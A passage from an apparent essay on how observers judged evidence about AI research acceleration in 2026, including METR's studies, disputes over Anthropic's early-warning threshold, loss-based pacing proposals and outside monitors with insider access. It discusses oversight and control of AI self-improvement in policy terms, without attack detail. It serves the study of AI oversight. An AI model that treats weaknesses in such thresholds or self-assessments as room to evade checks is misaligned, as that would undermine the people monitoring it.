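Mowshowitz has a good case that the direction was clear, because the earlier estimate was public, although hindsight could make anyone feel that way. He is less persuasive when he asks why anyone needed METR to confirm what the companies said. The companies are interested parties, and an outside check has some value even if it confirms their claims. Mowshowitz was more cautious about what comes next than some of the people he criticised. He thinks it slightly less likely than not that AI will be able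 to take over AI research in 2027, and he worries that others now treat that outcome as the baseline.

Other observers barely changed their views. One sceptic said METR's study "is missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence. Ramez Naam objected that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work. He relied mainly on data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic had not released equally detailed figures, so he and METR were partly describing different companies.

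OpenAI's own publications supported both sides. On 18 November it reported only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, on a metric similar to METR's. Four days later it released pretraining losses that had been falling much faster since early 2026. Readers could reasonably be reassured or alarmed, depending on whether they thought benchmark scores or pretraining losses were the better guide.

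Where people live and work also affects what they take for granted. Todd observed in the spring that most people were debating whether AI had reached a plateau, while people in Silicon Valley were debating whether its growth was exponential or faster. The same news would have surprised the first group much more than the second.

### Agreeing on a threshold beforehand

One remedy is for observers to decide in advance which results would change their minds. This makes it harder to raise the standard later or to claim that the result was no surprise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes that governments reconsider their plans if AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if it has "substantially automated" more than half of AI research.

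The second trigger shows how hard it is to word triggers clearly. Language models wrote most of the first draft of that report, while people directed, checked and revised it. Readers could disagree about whether that counts as substantially automated research, since some could say that people did the part that mattered.

Anthropic's safety policy commits the company to watch for signs that AI is dramatically speeding up its research. When Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that the risk was low, METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Much of the case rested on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too vaguely worded, and the report did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it.

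The dispute returned in the autumn, when METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. Cotra, who had read both METR's study and the policy, thought that Anthropic had crossed the line for "dramatic acceleration". The threshold was supposed to settle the argument, but it was now disputed too.

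Better wording would help only up to a point, because the speed-up itself is so uncertain. METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3, so if the threshold is 2, honest experts can disagree about whether the company has reached it. Observers can also disagree even when a company says that it has reached a threshold. In *2027*, therandomarchivist reports that OpenAI rated its Astra 6.2 model "High" for AI self-improvement, but still considers it an open question whether AI has begun to improve itself in earnest.

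thezvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI proposed that companies publish their pretraining loss and use it to pace development. Loss is much easier to measure precisely than a speed-up in research. But nobody knows beforehand which abilities will appear at which loss, so a threshold based on loss might be in the wrong place. Setting the threshold at a dangerous ability would avoid that problem, but people would argue about whether a model had crossed it.

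A workable threshold probably has to apply to an estimate, since the true value is unknown. Anthropic could promise, for example, to take a particular precaution as soon as a named outside group puts the chance that research has doubled in speed above 30 percent. This would sometimes cause false alarms, but the company and its critics could at least agree on whether the condition had been met. It would also require an outsider with access to the data. Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's, which is close to Grace's idea of a fire warden, although access alone doesn't give them the authority to stop a project. For now the company still assesses itself, and McCandlish promised in November that it would soon publish its own analysis of where it stands against its policy.
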